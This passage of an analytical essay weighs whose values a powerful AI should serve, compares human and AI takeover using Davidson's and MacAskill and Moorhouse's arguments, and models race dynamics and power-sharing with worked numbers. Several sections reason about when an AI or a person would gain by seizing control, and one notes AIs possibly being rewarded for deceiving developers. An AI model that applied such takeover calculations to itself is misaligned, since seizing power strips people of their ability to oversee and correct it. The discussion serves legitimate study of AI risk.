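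So Hanson could be right that humans and AIs pose a similar threat to our values, and the right response might be to fear our descendants more rather than to fear AI less. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thinks we should take that seriously, but he rejects the charge that it amounts to brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that would create a paperclip-maker, and you divert it to a button that would create someone else, you haven't changed anyone's mind.

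### The poisoned banana

Yudkowsky and those who agree with him have little patience with the question of whose values an AI should serve. As Carlsmith paraphrases them, people who ask it are like monkeys fighting over a poisoned banana. They think that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, it will kill everyone, including the people who build it, so nobody gains by building it first.

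The strength of this reply depends on how likely it is that whoever builds the AI can control it. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally likely to build it, and Anna values her own future at 100, Ben's at 5 and an uncontrolled machine's at 0. The table compares how much she gains if control becomes ten percentage points more likely with how much she gains if her chance of beating Ben rises by ten points.

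| Chance that the builder can control the AI | Gain from making control more likely | Gain from improving her odds against Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.25 | 0.48 |
| 55% | 5.25 | 5.23 |
| 90% | 5.25 | 8.55 |

If control is very unlikely, Anna should work with Ben to make it possible, even though she would find his future almost worthless. But the more progress they make, the more she gains by competing with him. For people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism, his reply is therefore a good reason to postpone the quarrel. Carlsmith gives two reasons to discuss it anyway: people have long experience of living with others who want different things, which could help in thinking about AIs, and anyone who calls AIs the common enemy assumes that Hanson is wrong.

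Yudkowsky also wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* that the good guys would not build an AI around ideas its programmers happen to favour, such as libertarianism or socialism. Once control becomes possible, people would have much less reason to care who won if they could all be sure that the winner's AI would follow Coherent Extrapolated Volition instead.

The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is more pessimistic about the winners. It argues that people who run AI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to humanity's. An AI that follows instructions is also probably easier to build than one that pursues good values. The first very powerful AIs would then take orders from a few people, and everyone else would have to worry about those people's values.

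### Takeover by a person and takeover by a machine

Tom Davidson's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) began by comparing an average human with an average AI. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors when they could get away with it, and people still often gain by behaving badly. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AIs only for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them more closely than anyone can watch a person. Davidson thought that the AIs of early 2025 met human moral standards better than people do, and he expected this to continue. But he acknowledged that developers might reward more capable AIs for deceiving them, which would make good behaviour weaker evidence of good values.

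However, whoever takes over the world would not be an average person or AI. Davidson thinks this matters because we are much less certain about the values of future AIs than about human values. Suppose values are scored so that higher is better, with human scores following a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and AI scores one with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. If only those who score below 30 ever seize power, the humans who do so score 26 on average and the AIs 18, even though AIs as a whole score higher than humans.

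Davidson then argues that this overstates the effect, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate aims than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. Suppose the same proportions of humans and AIs in the example seize power, but those who do are now the ones with the fewest scruples, and the correlation between scruples and good values is only 0.3. The humans who take over then score 43 on average and the AIs 47. If the correlation is above about 0.54, the humans score higher. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but they might still have given it fairly decent aims.

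The correlation may be stronger for humans, since people who want to rule the world are unusually likely to be narcissistic or ruthless. Davidson also thinks humans are more likely to do evil out of sadism or revenge, whereas an AI with alien goals would have no reason to. He expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would, for example in dealing with threats, though a human who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too. However, a ruler who is secure and very rich has less to gain from cruelty.

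He also worries that future training will consist largely of automated tasks, such as writing software, in which developers reward an AI for success and not for kindness. An AI might then come to want steady progress, tidy code and no wasted effort, and a universe devoted to those things could have almost no value for us. Even so, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had previously considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

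Their disagreement may depend on how much weight each gives to the worst human rulers. Suppose an AI takeover has a 30 per cent chance of producing a future worth 50, and otherwise produces one worth nothing, so its expected value is 15. A human takeover has a 50 per cent chance of producing a future worth 50, a 10 per cent chance of a cruel one worth −200, and otherwise produces one worth nothing, so its expected value is 5. If the chance of cruelty falls to 5 per cent, the two takeovers have the same expected value. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to settle the matter. Someone who gives more weight to suffering than to lost happiness will also find human takeover harder to accept.

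### Who would converge with whom

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three possible worlds, which differ in who would come to understand what is good and be motivated to pursue it if people had good conditions for reflection. The table shows what losing would mean for Anna in each world.

| Who converges | If a human wins | If an AI wins |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Nearly worthless | Nearly worthless |
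| Humans, but not aliens or AIs | Good | Nearly worthless |
| A large fraction of humans, aliens and AIs | Good | Probably good |

Losing to a human would be much like losing to an AI in the first and last of these worlds, but it would be a disaster only in the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of an early draft expected even a global dictator to have a good chance of creating a wonderful future. These readers expected this because they were very confident of broad convergence.

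People who fear AI but trust humanity usually assume that humans converge and AIs don't, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find the least plausible of the three possibilities. They think people's shared preferences are far too weak to lead everyone to a target as narrow as a nearly perfect future. Something independent of those preferences would have to lead people there, such as stronger arguments for one view or experiences whose value is obvious to whoever has them, and it would probably lead other kinds of minds there too.

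This is a good argument, but it has two gaps. First, whatever makes people's values converge might affect only minds that can feel. If the badness of pain is obvious only to beings that suffer it, humans could converge with each other, and with conscious aliens, but not with an AI that feels nothing. Second, the argument concerns futures that achieve most of the value they could. Anna might give 40 out of 100 to the future a typical human would build and almost nothing to a typical AI's, without agreeing with either about the best possible future. So humans alone may be unlikely to agree on a nearly perfect future, but quite possibly they would be much more satisfied with one another's futures than with an AI's. Carlsmith's guess that a great many humans would do far better than paperclips is compatible with this weaker claim.

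### Whether extreme stakes justify seeking power

Even if almost nobody converges, a person may gain little by gathering power for their own values. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, someone who starts with a billionth of all power and multiplies it by a hundred gains only about a millionth of what total control would bring.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with what the same person could do if there is broad convergence. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving humanity would achieve 10 per cent of the value it could. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand then adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or one millionth, of that possible value. They think that someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than this, so they advise most people to act as if there is broad convergence.

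The calculation measures both gains as fractions of the best possible future, so it treats that future as equally important to the person in both worlds. MacAskill cares less about the world without convergence, because he expects that his reflective values there would be closer to common sense and less concerned with the whole universe, whereas Anna would care equally about both worlds. The calculation also leaves out how likely each world is.

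Another assumption is that a hundred times the power brings a hundred times the value, as it would for someone with linear values. Dan would have half of what he wants if his town had about a millionth of the universe. Increasing its share a hundredfold from a billionth would raise his satisfaction from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent. He has a strong reason to want a secure, modest share, but very little reason to want to rule.

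Suppose Eva leads a powerful state or AI company. She has a 10 per cent chance of ending up in control of everything if humanity survives, and she could double that chance by neglecting safety, which would reduce the chance of survival from 80 to 60 per cent. If nobody converges and she places no value on her rivals' futures, the expected value of the future rises from 8 per cent of the best possible (0.8 × 0.1) to 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2). This gain is forty thousand times as large as the ordinary person's. If there is broad convergence and a surviving humanity would achieve 10 per cent of the possible value, her gamble reduces the expected value from 8 to 6 per cent. She should therefore take the gamble if she thinks the chance that nobody converges is above one in three. If convergence would lead humanity to achieve half of the possible value, the chance would have to be above about 71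 per cent.

So the advice to act as if people converge is much less secure for the people whose decisions matter most. But Eva has other reasons for restraint. She is likely to overestimate her chances and how much better her values are than other people's. If she might be wrong about what is good, she should also worry that concentrating power leaves fewer views represented in any bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that there may be separate arguments against seeking power. Surely one is that Eva would be risking billions of other people's lives to improve her own odds.

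### If every leader reasons this way

Eva's calculation also assumes her rivals would carry on as before. In the next table, Anna and Ben each lead an AI project and choose whether to be careful or to race. The last two columns show Anna's expected score if she rates Ben's future 0 out of 100 and if she rates it 50.

| What they do | Chance of avoiding disaster | Anna's chance of winning if they avoid it | Score if Ben's future is worth 0 | Score if it is worth 50 |
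|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 80% | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| Only Anna races | 60% | 80% | 48 | 54 |
| Only Ben races | 60% | 20% | 12 | 36 |
| Both race | 30% | 50% | 15 | 22.5 |

If Anna considers Ben's future worthless, she does better by racing, whatever he does. If he thinks the same of hers, both race and each gets 15, instead of the 40 each would get if both were careful. If each values the other's future at 50, both do better by being careful. On these figures, if both are being careful, Anna has no reason to start racing as long as she values Ben's future at 29 or more. They can avoid the race without their values converging, but each has to believe that the other's victory would be tolerable, and that the other thinks the same about theirs.

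A leader who publicly says that losing to any rival would be as bad as losing to a machine makes the race more likely, even if the claim is false, because rivals will expect that leader to race and may start first. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts something similar among the first groups to control very capable AIs. Any group that waits risks an attack by a more vicious one, so the first to have such an AI would probably use it to stop everyone else, even at great risk.

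Carlsmith suggests reducing this danger by giving every party less to gain from seizing control. Suppose Anna values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and the future she expects if she doesn't try at 10. On those numbers alone, she should try if her chance of success is above 10 per cent. If the others credibly promise her a share worth 40, her chance must be above 40 per cent. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants paperclips, and to humans who fear that the AI's owners will leave them with nothing. The others don't have to like Anna's values, or even care about her, if institutions can guarantee her share. Sharing power would be useful even if value isn't fragile, because people also fear oppression and exploitation by rivals whose values are much like their own.

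This works only if the promise is believable and a takeover is difficult. If Anna thinks the others are as likely to break their word as to keep it, a takeover is worth trying with only a 20 per cent chance of success. If she is 99.9 per cent certain to win, a takeover is worth more to her than even a share worth 99, and only her scruples can stop her. Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI that could take over very easily.

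The kind of resources the others share with Anna also matters, because she could use computers or weapons to overturn the settlement. Rights to distant galaxies would not help her win a war now, but they would be worthless to her unless somebody could still enforce them when her ships arrived.
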